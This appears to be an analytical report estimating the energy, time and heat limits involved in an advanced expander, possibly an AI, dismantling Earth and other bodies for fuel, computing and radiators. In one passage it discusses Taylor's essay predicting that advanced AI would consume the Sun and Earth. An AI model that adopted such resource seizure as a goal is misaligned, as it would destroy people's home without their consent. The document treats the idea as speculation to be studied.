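Even with such a reactor, a planet would be a poor substitute for its star. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis, 2024) describes a future in which the energy demands of computing turn the Earth into a fusion-powered machine. The paper calls this a temporary solution, because even if the machine used almost all of the Earth's atoms, it would run out of fuel much sooner than the star. This is consistent with the figure of 17,000 years, which is a very small part of the Sun's ten-billion-year life.

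### Converting the whole mass

A planet can supply at most the energy equivalent of its mass, $E = mc^2$. For the Earth, that is 5.4 × 10^41 joules, about 2,600 times as much as fusing its rock into iron would release.

The proposed methods use black holes. Olson imagines feeding matter into microscopic ones. In theory, black holes emit Hawking radiation, and smaller ones emit more. A hole with a mass of a billion kilograms would emit more than 10^14 watts, and an expander could run heat engines on the radiation. But the hole would be hundreds of times smaller than a proton (own calculation), so pushing matter into it would be very hard. Olson calls mass conversion the least conservative technology in the model, and describes the estimates of how fast and how thoroughly it could work as "effectively pure guesses".

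Another method, the Penrose mechanism, draws energy from a black hole's rotation by dropping matter close to it. Wright and colleagues calculate that converting one Jupiter mass this way at 40 percent efficiency would supply about as much power as the Sun for five billion years. At the same efficiency, Earth's mass would supply that much power for about 18 million years.

### The planet beside its star

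The Sun emits about 1.2 × 10^44 joules over ten billion years. The Earth's share of this, one part in 2.2 billion, follows from geometry. Seen from the Sun, the planet is a disk of radius $R$ at a distance $d$, and the light spreads over a sphere of area $4\pi d^2$:

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{6{,}371\ \text{km}}{2 \times 149.6\ \text{million km}}\right)^2 \approx \frac{1}{2.2\ \text{billion}}$$

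The Sun emits more energy in five years than the Earth receives from it in ten billion years. An expander gains very little by covering a planet with solar panels if it can put them anywhere around the star.

The energy an expander could get from a planet's own matter depends on how it can convert that matter to energy. Using the Earth's deuterium, uranium and thorium as fuel would add less than one part in a trillion to the Sun's lifetime output. Fusing the Earth's rock into iron would add less than two parts in a million.

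Complete conversion changes this dramatically. If the expander can convert planets but takes only light from the star, the Earth is worth

$$\frac{5.4 \times 10^{41}}{1.2 \times 10^{44}} \approx 0.4\%$$

of the Sun's lifetime output. The reason is that stars use their mass so inefficiently. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a star like the Sun radiates away only about 0.07 percent of its mass over its life. A planet that gives up all of its mass therefore counts for about 1,500 times as much, kilogram for kilogram, as a star that only shines.

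Once the expander can convert stellar matter too, the Earth's share of the available energy falls back to three in a million, the ratio of its mass to the Sun's. The Sun's total mass-energy is about 1.8 × 10^47 joules. To use it, the expander would need star lifting or some way to bring a black hole to the Sun.

The 0.4 percent figure is also too high because an expander with a machine that converts planets could use it on lifeless ones too. With the masses given earlier, converting all the planets would yield 2.4 × 10^44 joules, twice the Sun's lifetime output, with nearly all of it coming from the giant planets. Wright and colleagues, who round to powers of ten, write that this would provide no more energy than the Sun provides "for free" over its lifetime. Counting the planets' energy as well as sunlight reduces the Earth's share to 0.15 percent (own calculation).

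That share would probably shrink. A machine that can use Jupiter's hydrogen as fuel should be able to use the Sun's as well, so the remaining obstacle would be getting gas off the star. An expander might solve that problem long before it had used up the giant planets.

Stored energy has an advantage over starlight in that an expander can release it as fast as its machinery allows. Converting all of the Earth's mass to energy over a million years would provide the power of 44 Suns. Wright and colleagues accept that a civilization could exceed its star's output for a while by using up planets, but they expect long-lived civilizations to rely almost entirely on starlight, since the Sun has most of the system's readily available energy and most of its mass. A companion paper, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues,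 2014), points out that a civilization could also release the star's energy faster, for instance by feeding the star to a black hole. An expander short of power could therefore get much more from the star than from any planet, provided it had the technology.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues similarly distinguish a luminosity limit, set by the light of the stars within reach, from a higher limit set by all the mass within reach. They suggest that a growing civilization may switch from light to mass if mass is the more efficient source. A planet's energy matters most around that switch, and very little before or after it.

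### The Sun as the main prize

*On Eating the Sun* (Taylor, 2025) measures energy by the computing it allows. The essay's central claim is that computers need much more energy in the form of mass than as power. Lloyd's limit on speed has a counterpart for memory. A reversible computer, which never discards information, could in principle recover the energy it uses at each step, so it would need a huge stock of mass-energy but only a modest supply of power. Taylor therefore expects advanced AI to turn at least half of the Sun into machines and fuel, probably within 10,000 years.

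The speed limit comes from quantum mechanics. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, starts from a theorem that a system with average energy $E$ needs at least a time $\pi\hbar/2E$ to change into a fully distinguishable state, where $\hbar$ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. If every logical operation involves such a change, then

$$\text{operations per second} \le \frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

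One kilogram of matter has 9 × 10^16 joules of mass-energy, which allows at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't change the total. The Earth could perform at most 3 × 10^75 operations per second and the Sun about 10^81 (own calculation).

A computer at this limit would have to convert all of its mass into energy, and Lloyd compares its memory to a plasma at a billion degrees. Correcting errors is an even greater problem. Lloyd estimates that even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, a one-kilogram machine would need a flow of 4 × 10^26 watts to carry the errors away as heat. That is slightly more than the Sun's entire output, so computers at this limit would run short of power long before they ran short of mass.

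Lloyd gives a lower figure of about 10^40 operations per second for a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores roughly one bit per atom. Power would still be the constraint at that speed. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules (Landauer's limit). At the same error rate, each kilogram would need about 3 × 10^9 watts, so the whole solar output could support about 10^17 kilograms (own calculation). That is the mass of an asteroid some 45 kilometres across, a tiny fraction of the Earth's. Spreading the same power over more matter and running it more slowly would add memory, but it would not add operations unless the machines also ran colder or made fewer errors.

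Later work by Lloyd strengthens this objection to Taylor's argument. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, show that error correction keeps consuming blank memory however low the error rate. The energy used therefore grows with the length of the computation, even in a reversible computer. Taylor is right that such a machine can use far less power than today's computers, but a long computation still needs a continuing supply of energy.

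The speed limit is also open to challenge. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designs quantum systems in which the number of steps per second, relative to the energy, grows without bound as the computation gets longer. The system's state is spread over many steps at once, so the system passes through only about three fully distinguishable states however many operations it performs. Jordan concludes that energy alone does not limit computing speed, and that a real limit needs further assumptions, for example about how densely matter can store information. This weakens the claim that a kilogram of hydrogen must be worth as much as a kilogram of anything else, though it doesn't make the Sun worthless for computing.

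Mass could matter more to an expander willing to wait. Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a joule could eventually erase up to 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. By their figures, the Earth's mass-energy used in that far future would power more computing than all the matter in the observable universe could now. Every other kilogram of matter gains by the same factor, so the Earth has no special advantage. Since rock lasts far longer than stars shine, the gain from waiting also makes it less urgent to take a planet for its energy.

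Taylor suggests one use for the Earth beyond its share of the mass: "eating the Earth" would probably provide enough computing power to work out how to eat the Sun. That could matter to an AI that starts here and still has to invent the technology. An expander that already knew the method when it reached a distant living planet wouldn't need that step.

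## How could a planet be taken apart, and how long would it take?

A star can easily supply the energy to take a planet apart. The Sun emits enough in about a week to separate all of the Earth's material. Heat limits how fast the work can go, because machinery that lifts rock off a planet also warms the planet, which can lose that heat only slowly through its surface. Dismantling a planet could therefore take tens of thousands of years, rather than the decades it seems to need.

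### Binding energy

Imagine peeling a planet from the outside in, one thin shell at a time, and carrying each shell far away. Suppose the planet has the same density $\rho$ throughout. When it has shrunk to a radius $r$, it still has a mass of $\frac{4}{3}\pi r^3\rho$, and the next shell has a mass of $4\pi r^2\rho\,dr$. Lifting that shell away takes an energy of $G/r$ times the product of the two masses, where $G$ is the gravitational constant. Adding up all the shells gives

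$$U = \int_0^R \frac{G}{r}\left(\tfrac{4}{3}\pi r^3\rho\right)\left(4\pi r^2\rho\right)dr = \tfrac{16}{15}\pi^2 G\rho^2R^5 = \frac{3GM^2}{5R}$$

where $M$ is the planet's total mass and $R$ its original radius.

For the Earth, this formula gives 2.24 × 10^32 joules. But the Earth is denser toward the centre, so more of its mass lies deep in its gravitational field. Using the density profile that geophysicists infer from earthquake waves raises the figure to 2.49 × 10^32 joules, or 7.6 days of solar output. The figure for Mercury is 1.8 × 10^30 joules, less than a hundredth as much.

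Among planets of equal density, binding energy grows with the fifth power of the radius, while mass grows with the cube. The table compares four worlds. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) gives the surface figures for Mercury and the Earth, and most of the other figures are this report's own calculations. The largest planet is assumed to have 1.54 times the Earth's radius.

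| World | Lifting a kilogram from the surface | Average per kilogram | Whole body, in solar output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon like Europa | 2 million joules | 1.2 million joules | 2.6 minutes |
| Mercury | 9 million | 5.5 million | 79 minutes |
| Earth | 63 million | 42 million | 7.6 days |
| Rocky planet of five Earth masses | 200 million | 135 million | 4 months |

The average is lower than the surface figure because a planet's gravity weakens as it loses mass. On average, lifting a kilogram of the Earth away takes about as much energy as burning two kilograms of dry wood releases.

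Dismantling the Earth using only the sunlight that falls on it would take 46 million years, even if all of that energy went into lifting material without any losses (own calculation). To finish sooner, an expander would have to beam in power from collectors elsewhere around the star or fuse hydrogen from the planet's water.

### Launching the material

The most direct method is the mass driver, a long track of electromagnets that accelerates a container, without rocket fuel, until it is fast enough to leave the planet. That speed is 4.3 kilometres per second for Mercury and 11.2 for the Earth.

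Bradbury (1999), in *SPACE*, proposed covering Mercury with mass drivers powered by a growing array of solar collectors in space. Bradbury expected the work to take 11 days with nanotechnology that copies itself very quickly, and estimated that the array could then take apart every other planet except Jupiter and Saturn in 12 years. Leitl (1999) replied there that Mercury's surface is already hot for machines, and that a little more incoming power would make it intolerable.

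Blowing the planet up would not save energy, because the explosion would have to overcome the same gravity. In *Xenology*, Freitas (1979) puts the energy needed for the Earth at about 2 × 10^32 joules. An explosion would also scatter the material, and the expander would have to collect it from orbits around the star.

### Spinning a planet apart

Dyson described a gentler method in a 1966 paper, *The Search for Extraterrestrial Technology*. Freitas gives the main steps:

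1. Lay conducting cables around the planet along its lines of latitude and run a weak current through them, which creates a magnetic field.
2. Send a continuous stream of electrical generators past in orbit, with magnetic fields that oppose the planet's. Each generator gives up some of its orbital motion and makes the planet spin slightly faster.
3. Continue until a planet of the Earth's size turns once every 100 minutes. The equator is then ready to lift off, and the planet sheds material as the generators keep pushing.

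In Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, an interview recorded in 1998, Dyson said the planet would become a disc. He credited the idea to Stapledon and suggested that aliens might have used it to get building material, but he didn't recommend it.

Freitas estimates that spinning the Earth fast enough to shed material would take about 4 × 10^30 joules, which looks ten times too low. The day would have to shorten to 100 minutes, making the rotation about 14 times faster than it is now. Rotational energy grows with the square of the rotation rate, so it would rise about 200-fold, from 2 × 10^29 to 4 × 10^31 joules (own calculation). That is a sixth of the Earth's binding energy, and the generators would have to supply the rest as the planet came apart.

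Armagh Planetarium says that spinning up a planet like Jupiter this way would take tens of thousands of years. The method's main advantage is that most of the energy goes into the planet's motion, without launchers on the ground. Electrical resistance in the cables and friction as the planet changed shape would still produce some heat. The expander would also have to keep replacing the cables, because the ground under them would be breaking away.

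### Armstrong and Sandberg's model of Mercury

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out a version of Bradbury's plan that takes decades instead of days. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mass drivers, the launched material becomes collectors orbiting the Sun, and the collectors beam more power back to the mass drivers. The main assumptions are:

- The collectors deliver one third of the sunlight they catch to Mercury as usable power.
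- One tenth of that power launches material. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds, reprocessing and losses.
- Making material into collectors and moving them into the right orbits takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. In the model, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

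The reason is exponential growth, which a rough check makes visible (own calculation):

1. At Mercury's distance, a square metre of collector catches about 9,000 watts. It delivers 3,000 watts to the planet, of which 300 launch material.
2. Launching a kilogram takes 9 million joules, so in five years 300 watts can launch about 5,300 kilograms.
3. Half of this becomes new collectors, enough for about 670 square metres.

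If each five-year cycle counts as a single step, the swarm grows 670-fold per cycle. Growing from one square kilometre to a complete sphere requires a 4 × 10^16-fold increase, which takes about six cycles, or 30 years. The starting size makes little difference, since a probe that began with one square metre of panels would need only about ten more years.

For the Earth, the same assumptions give much slower growth, because the gravity is stronger and the sunlight weaker. Each square metre of collector would supply the energy for about 14 more in five years, and a swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun would be complete after about 75 years (own calculation). A collector made from the Earth's rock would take about four months to collect as much energy as was spent on its material. The energy required would therefore not deter an expander that still had starlight to collect.

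Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details matter little as long as the feedback loop works, though they mention problems such as crowded orbits and cooling Mercury's core during disassembly. The loop also has to include the launchers and factories, whose numbers must grow along with the power supply. Sandberg has since called this the main difficulty, because it requires working out how many of each machine to build at each moment.

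Harry also expects a swarm made from Mercury to take "a matter of decades", but that swarm would use 0.7 percent of the planet and capture about one percent of the sunlight. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) puts the construction time for a swarm with the mass of Jupiter at much longer than a thousand years.

### Waste heat

In the last years of the Mercury model, a large part of the Sun's output would be flowing into a small planet. A surface of area $A$ at temperature $T$ can radiate at most

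$$P = \sigma A T^4$$

where $\sigma$ is 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Kelvins are degrees counted from absolute zero, so room temperature is about 293 K. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) points out that this law also limits how much energy people can use on the Earth without overheating it.

thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, applies the law to Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. If the Sun's whole output reached Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would have to be at about 97,000 K to radiate it away. The planet's iron and silicate rock melt at around 2,000 K and boil at around 3,000 K. Tantalum hafnium carbide, which has one of the highest melting points of any known material, melts at about 4,000 K.

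The expander would have to limit the power to what the surface can radiate, or its machines would melt. Like the post, the table assumes that the planet has to radiate one joule of waste heat for every joule used for lifting (own calculation).

| Surface temperature | Heat radiated per square metre | Time for Mercury | Time for the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 57 kilowatts | 13,000 years | 270,000 years |
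| 2,000 K | 0.9 megawatts | 840 years | 17,000 years |
| 3,000 K | 4.6 megawatts | 170 years | 3,400 years |
| 4,000 K | 15 megawatts | 50 years | 1,100 years |

At 2,000 K, for example, the Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres radiates 4.6 × 10^20 watts. With the same power going into lifting, supplying the 2.49 × 10^32 joules needed takes 5.4 × 10^11 seconds, or 17,000 years.

The blog post concludes that dismantling Mercury would take decades to millennia longer than 31 years. A commenter under *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators*, a post about the limits of self-copying machines, also argues that dismantling the Earth in less than a thousand years would require shedding at least megawatts of heat per square metre.

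The heat limit is a much weaker objection to Harry's small swarm, because lifting 0.7 percent of Mercury would take only about ten years at 2,000 K (own calculation). The limit would not stop a patient expander from dismantling a planet the size of the Earth, but it would keep the planet from being a quick source of material.

### Shrinkage and efficiency

These times are too short in one respect, because the planet's surface shrinks as the work goes on. The gravity weakens too, and the two effects combine in a simple way. Lifting a kilogram from the surface takes $GM/R$, so if lifting power equals the heat radiated, the planet loses mass at a rate of

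$$\frac{4\pi R^2\sigma T^4}{GM/R} = \frac{3\sigma T^4}{G\rho}$$

The radius cancels out, so at a given temperature, planets of the same density lose material equally fast, whatever their size. For the Earth's density at 2,000 K, the rate is about 7.4 billion tonnes per second, which would lower the Earth's surface by around 150 metres a year at first. For a uniform planet, allowing for shrinkage multiplies the total time by 5/3, so the Earth would take roughly 28,000 years instead of 17,000 (own calculation).

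For planets of the same density, the time is therefore proportional to mass. A rocky planet of five Earth masses would take nearly 200,000 years, more than five times as long as Earth, because its stronger gravity compresses it to a higher density. A moon like Europa would take about 110 years, although it is partly ice, which would boil away at that temperature. It also follows that ten bodies would yield material ten times as fast as one body of the same density, whatever their sizes.

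Efficiency matters even more than size. If a fraction $\eta$ of the power goes into lifting and the rest becomes heat, the time is proportional to $(1-\eta)/\eta$. For the Earth at 2,000 K, ignoring shrinkage, this gives (own calculation):

| Share of power that goes into lifting | Time for the Earth |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 150,000 years |
| 50 percent | 17,000 years |
| 90 percent | 1,900 years |
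| 99 percent | 170 years |
| 99.9 percent | 17 years |

The first row matches the Mercury model's figure of one tenth if all the remaining power becomes heat on the planet. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, because an expander could launch raw rock and refine it in space, where heat is easier to get rid of. Only the losses from receiving power and launching would then heat the planet.

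High efficiency would still be hard to reach. In *Planetary Dismantlement*, Bradbury (1999) suggested beaming power down as laser light of a single colour, which receivers might convert to electricity with 70 to 90 percent efficiency. Even with perfect launchers, losses of 10 percent in the receivers would keep the Earth's dismantling time at about 1,900 years. The expander could put the receivers in orbit and send the power down by cable. Armstrong and Sandberg cite launcher designs that would in theory waste almost nothing, but these depend on superconductors. Known superconductors work only when cold, so the expander would have to refrigerate them on a surface hot enough to melt rock.

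### Ways round the heat limit

People have proposed many ways to remove more heat from the planet or put less in. Several would work better on Mercury than on Earth.

Bradbury suggested letting the planet absorb some of the heat at first, which would also soften the rock. But a planet can absorb little heat compared with its binding energy, the energy needed to take it apart. Warming the whole Earth by 3,000 degrees would take around 2 × 10^31 joules, less than a tenth of Earth's binding energy (own calculation). The heat would also spread inward slowly, travelling only about 25 metres in ten years at the rate thequantummilkman gives for silicate rock.

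Bradbury also suggested launching molten rock in heat-resistant containers and letting it cool in space. Heating a kilogram of cold rock to 3,000 K takes about three million joules. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes 5.5 million joules on average, so the cargo could carry away a great deal of waste heat. On Earth, the cargo could carry away all the waste heat only if losses were below about 7 percent of the lifting energy (own calculation). The true limit is stricter because most of Earth's rock is already hot and can absorb less. Still, a very efficient expander could use this method to avoid the surface limit almost entirely.

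**Adding radiators.** Bradbury imagined growing tall diamond stalks from the surface, pumping coolant up through them and spreading radiators between their tops. The structure would have to support its own weight. thequantummilkman suggests using orbital rings, fast-moving bands of material around a planet that could support platforms above the ground. To dismantle the Earth in a century with radiators at 2,000 K and half the power becoming heat, the expander would need a radiating area about 170 times the Earth's surface area. A sphere with that area would be 13 times as wide as the Earth (own calculation).

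The expander could also boil the planet away instead of keeping its surface solid. The Sun's whole output would heat Mercury's surface to about 97,000 K. At that temperature the average iron atom moves at about six kilometres per second, faster than Mercury's escape speed, so the planet would evaporate into space. The same power would heat the Earth's larger surface to only about 60,000 K, at which the average iron atom moves at less than half the Earth's escape speed (own calculation). Some atoms would still move fast enough to escape, but a large part of the energy would leave as radiation.

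thequantummilkman suggests aiming sunlight at Mercury with mirrors to do this. Mirrors alone would not work, because focused sunlight cannot make anything hotter than the surface of the Sun, about 5,800 K. The expander would have to convert the sunlight into electricity and then into laser or microwave beams, leaving the unavoidable waste heat at the collectors. Sandberg has explained that the original plan assumed this kind of conversion, not giant mirrors.

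Catching the vapour is another problem. Bradbury proposed surrounding the planet with cool surfaces on which the vapour could condense, placed at distances where different elements would settle separately. Nobody has worked out how much material such a system would lose.

Light exerts a slight pressure, so a beam aimed at one edge of a planet could spin it fast enough to shed material. By thequantummilkman's estimate, the Sun's entire output could bring Mercury's equator to escape speed in 11 years. Earth would take roughly 400 years to start shedding material (own calculation). To stay below 2,000 K, Earth's surface would have to reflect all but about a millionth of the light, and no known mirror is that good.

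**Throwing material to passing spacecraft.** In another of thequantummilkman's schemes, launchers throw rock a few hundred metres up, where a heavy metal satellite scoops it up at orbital speed. Most of the heat from the collision stays in the satellite, which can cool off in space. About half of the energy would be useful. The scheme suits an airless world like Mercury, because in an atmosphere like the Earth's the satellite would burn up or slow down long before it reached the rock.

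**Using explosions or collisions.** Antimatter charges could blast rock off the surface without leaving machinery there to melt, so the ground could stay much hotter between blasts and lose heat faster. Smashing another body into the planet is less promising for a world as large as the Earth. If Ceres, the largest asteroid, struck the Earth at 50 kilometres per second, it would deliver about half a percent of the Earth's binding energy (own calculation), and much of that would only heat the rock.

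The easiest way to reduce the heat is to launch less rock. Removing a small fraction $\alpha$ of a uniform planet takes about $\frac{5}{3}\alpha$ of its binding energy. Sandberg now prefers very light foils that sunlight would hold in place. These would need so little material that the largest asteroids could supply it, leaving Mercury intact. He accepts that waste heat could slow mining if too much of it happens in one place, and sees this as another reason to spread the work over many asteroids. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan shows that dismantling a planet might be possible, but Sandberg no longer thinks a Dyson swarm requires it. An expander could still want the planet's matter for other purposes.

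### Air, oceans and a molten interior

Mercury has no oceans and almost no air. A life-bearing planet may well have both, and they would obstruct the work even if they added little to the energy required.

A container leaving the Earth's surface at 11 kilometres per second would be moving about as fast as a spacecraft returning from the Moon, but through air thousands of times denser. The expander would have to build its launchers above the air or remove the air first. Lifting the atmosphere away would use less than a second of the Sun's output, and lifting the oceans about four minutes. At the 2,000 K rate of 7.4 billion tonnes per second, removing the air would take about eight days and the water about six years (own calculation). Collecting that much gas and water would require different machinery from mining rock.

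Leaving the water in place would make the heat problem worse. Boiling all of the Earth's oceans takes only about ten seconds of the Sun's total output (own calculation), so they could absorb very little of the waste heat. The steam would form an atmosphere hundreds of times heavier than the present one and trap infrared radiation. Heat would escape from high in the steam while the ground became much hotter, so machines on the ground would fail at a lower power than estimated in the table.

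Water has one advantage, which is that an expander able to fuse ordinary hydrogen could get about 400 times the planet's binding energy from the oceans. It would then not need beamed power, but reactors on the planet would add their waste heat there, while collectors in orbit leave most of theirs in space.

The Earth's outer core is molten iron, and the heat inside the planet equals around four percent of its binding energy. With its surface at 2,000 K, the planet would need about 700 extra years to radiate this heat away. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that the heat of Mercury's core might help power the work there. The Earth's heat might do the same, but it could supply only a few percent of the energy needed.

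Losing the solid ground would be a bigger problem. Digging around 150 metres a year, the expander would get through the crust under the oceans in about 50 years and through the continents in a little over two centuries (own calculation). The mantle is mostly solid only because of the weight above it. As that weight was removed, the hot rock would melt, and the launchers would have to float on it or hang from structures above. A smaller or older living planet might have cooled further and be easier to work on.

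The order in which materials come out also matters. Mercury is about 70 percent metal, so metal is plentiful there once digging is well under way. But most of Earth's iron is in its core, beneath about two thirds of the planet's mass. An expander working at 2,000 K and wasting half its power would need around 19,000 years to reach the core (own calculation).

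## Which sources of matter would be used first?

An expander that only wanted sunlight would hardly need planets, because one large asteroid could supply enough thin sheeting to catch all of a star's light. It would want a planet's mass only if it had another use for matter, and the strongest candidate is cooling computers. A living planet would then be one possible source of matter among others, some taking slightly less effort to obtain and some hundreds of thousands of times more.

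### How much material collectors need

The mass of a complete swarm is the mass of one square metre of collector multiplied by the area of a sphere around the star. Per square metre, the heaviest proposed design has about two million times the mass of the lightest. The table shows what each design would use up around the Sun, calculated for this report from the published thicknesses and masses.

| Design | Mass per square metre | Distance from the Sun | Total in Earth masses | Equivalent |
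|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet light enough to float on sunlight | 0.78 grams | Earth's | 0.00004 | The asteroid Pallas |
| Iron film 0.001 mm thick | 8 grams | Mercury's | 0.00006 | A third of Ceres |
| Armstrong and Sandberg's budget | 3.9 kilograms | Mercury's | 0.03 | Half of Mercury |
| Layer one centimetre thick | 21 kilograms | Earth's | 1 | Earth |
| Dyson's habitable layer | 1,700 kilograms | Twice Earth's | 318 | Jupiter |

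Sandberg's Dyson Sphere FAQ on aleph.se describes the lightest design, a sheet so thin that the push of sunlight holds it up. A sheet that absorbs the light can weigh at most 0.78 grams per square metre. This limit is the same at any distance from the Sun, because gravity and sunlight weaken with distance in the same way. Sunlight pushes twice as hard on a perfect mirror, so a mirror could weigh twice as much (own calculation).

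Armstrong and Sandberg describe their budget of 3.92 kilograms as ample. They expect the mirrors, which would focus light onto heat engines, to be films about 0.001 millimetres thick on a network of stiffer struts. The film alone would use about 0.2 percent of the budgeted metal. The struts and engines would add to this, but probably not enough to use up half a planet.

Only Dyson's design needs more than the rocky planets can provide. It would take 318 Earth masses, but the Sun's planets together contain only about 86 Earth masses of heavy elements. The builders would have to use hydrogen and helium as filling, or get material from the Sun.

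Collectors on independent orbits also get in each other's way. Wright's later paper, *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, considers collectors on random orbits whose total area is $\tau$ times the area of the sphere. They catch a fraction

$$1 - e^{-\tau}$$

of the light. One sphere's worth of collectors catches 63 percent, a second adds 23 percent, a third 9 percent and a fourth 3 percent (own calculation). Wright expects a nearly complete swarm to have a few spheres' worth, which would multiply the totals in the table by about three. Beyond that, an extra collector adds almost nothing, however cheap it is.

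An expander with little material could save more of it by building close to the star. A sphere that radiates the Sun's whole output at 1,000 K has a radius of 23 million kilometres and about one fortieth the area of a sphere at the Earth's distance. In principle, its machines could turn 83 percent of the sunlight into useful work, compared with 95 percent for a sphere at 300 K (own calculation). Wright finds that once a swarm uses about ten percent of the starlight, adding more material gains very little per gram.

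### What else matter could buy

Matter could also be used to build computers. At the speeds Lloyd considered, a lack of power would limit them long before a lack of matter, so extra mass would serve mainly as memory.

Storage has no such limit, because doubling the mass of memory doubles its capacity. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a diamond that uses two carbon isotopes, carbon-12 and carbon-13, as zeros and ones and would store 5 × 10^22 bits per gram. The Earth has little carbon, but oxygen, magnesium, silicon and iron also have several stable isotopes. At one bit per atom, the Earth could store about 1.3 × 10^50 bits (own calculation).

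Even that much memory could fill up quickly. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) estimates that a computer running on the Sun's output at 290 K could perform at most about 10^47 bit operations per second. If it kept the result of every operation, it would fill an Earth-sized memory in about 20 minutes (own calculation). Most computing discards nearly all its intermediate results, so this figure is a poor guide to how much storage an expander would want. But an expander that had a use for permanent records could fill any amount of matter with them.

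Shielding would use even more matter. About ten tonnes of air above each square metre of the Earth's surface protects the ground from cosmic rays. One Earth mass of rock could give the same protection to only 0.2 percent of a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance (own calculation). But an expander could do without most of this rock by packing sensitive machines together, so that the outer ones shield the rest.

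The expansion might also need spare parts. Harry doubts that a swarm could last very long, because it would need constant steering to prevent one collision from setting off others, and asteroids would keep hitting it. But most of the wreckage would still be usable, so repairs would not have to use much new material.

### Cold radiators and Landauer's limit

The remaining use is getting rid of heat, and it gives the strongest reason to want a planet's mass. Landauer's limit says that erasing one bit at temperature $T$ releases at least

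$$E = kT\ln 2$$

of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. A computer at 30 K can therefore erase ten times as many bits per joule as one at 300 K. Refrigerating a computer below the temperature of its radiators doesn't help, since pumping the heat out uses at least as much energy as the computer saves. The radiators themselves have to be cold.

The heat a surface radiates per square metre is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature ($T^4$), so a radiator at 30 K needs 10,000 times the area of one at 300 K to give off the same total heat. The next table shows how thinly one Earth mass would have to be spread, assuming a complete shell that radiates only from its outer side (own calculation).

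| Temperature | Distance from the Sun, in astronomical units | One Earth mass gives, per square metre | Bits erased per joule, compared with 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 | 880 kilograms | 0.3 |
| 300 K | 1.7 | 7 kilograms | 1 |
| 100 K | 15 | 88 grams | 3 |
| 30 K | 172 | 0.7 grams | 10 |
| 10 K | 1,550 | 0.009 grams | 30 |

At 100 K, an Earth mass would make a shell that weighs about as much per square metre as office paper. At 30 K, it would make a film about 0.25 micrometres thick if it had the density of rock.

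Wright doubts that anything so thin would be useful, and suspects that even a shell a few millimetres thick is at or beyond the limit, because moving waste heat to the radiating surface also takes material. The film at 30 K would be thousands of times thinner than that, and far thinner than the wavelength of the infrared light it had to emit. Many materials radiate poorly when they are that thin. If a working radiator needs kilograms per square metre, an Earth mass could not make a complete shell even at 100 K.

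The returns also diminish quickly. Bits erased per second rise as $1/T$, while area rises as $1/T^4$, so at a fixed thickness

$$\text{computing rate} \propto (\text{mass})^{1/4}.$$

Doubling the radiator mass adds about 19 percent. An expander that had already turned 85 Earth masses into radiators would gain 0.3 percent from one more (own calculation). Wright concludes that builders would settle for fairly warm structures if matter is at all hard to obtain, though others, including Lacki in 2016, have argued for extremely cold ones.

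Wright's conclusion is less convincing for an expander with billions of years ahead of it. Dismantling the Earth takes at least as much energy as the Sun emits in 7.6 days. A 0.3 percent improvement in computing would make up for that in about seven years, or in 70 if the dismantling used ten times the minimum energy (own calculation). This small gain would continue for as long as the Sun shines.

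Wright's later paper shows that building several nested shells to reuse the same heat gains nothing for computers at Landauer's limit. The total amount of computation then depends only on the temperature of the outermost shell, and with imperfect engines the inner shells reduce the total. Bradbury proposed such a nest, which he called a Matrioshka brain after the Russian dolls, with each layer running on the waste heat of the one inside it. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* similarly suggests reusing heat in colder and colder layers down to about 3 K, the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe.

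Nesting does help if each operation uses a fixed amount of energy whatever the temperature, because each shell can reuse the same energy. Wright calculates that five shells between 1,000 K and 10 K could do work equal to 3.6 times the star's output. The three warmest would provide 2.2 times the output, and one Earth mass might be enough to build them if the coldest of the three needs only 80 grams per square metre (own calculation). An expander whose computers used far more energy than Landauer's limit might therefore have a better use for a planet than one whose computers reached the limit.

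A living planet is also poorly placed to supply matter for the coldest shells. Moving a kilogram from the Earth's orbit to a shell 172 astronomical units out takes about 440 million joules, ten times as much as lifting it off the Earth. A kilogram from Uranus would need only about 290 million joules, including the energy to lift it off the planet (own calculation). The Earth's closeness to the Sun would matter less if the expander made the film first, because at 0.7 grams per square metre, sunlight could just about push it outward. Signals would still take two days to cross the finished shell.

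### What each supply costs

Harry lists the energy needed to lift a kilogram off the surface of each of the main bodies in the solar system. For an expander that wants heavy elements, the average energy per kilogram over the whole body is more useful than the surface figure for small bodies and rocky planets. For giant planets and the Sun, each kilogram of heavy elements takes more energy to obtain than the list suggests, because most of the material lifted is hydrogen and helium.

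The table includes both changes (own calculation). For the giant planets and the Sun, it uses the surface figure throughout, which is somewhat too high if the expander dismantles the whole body.

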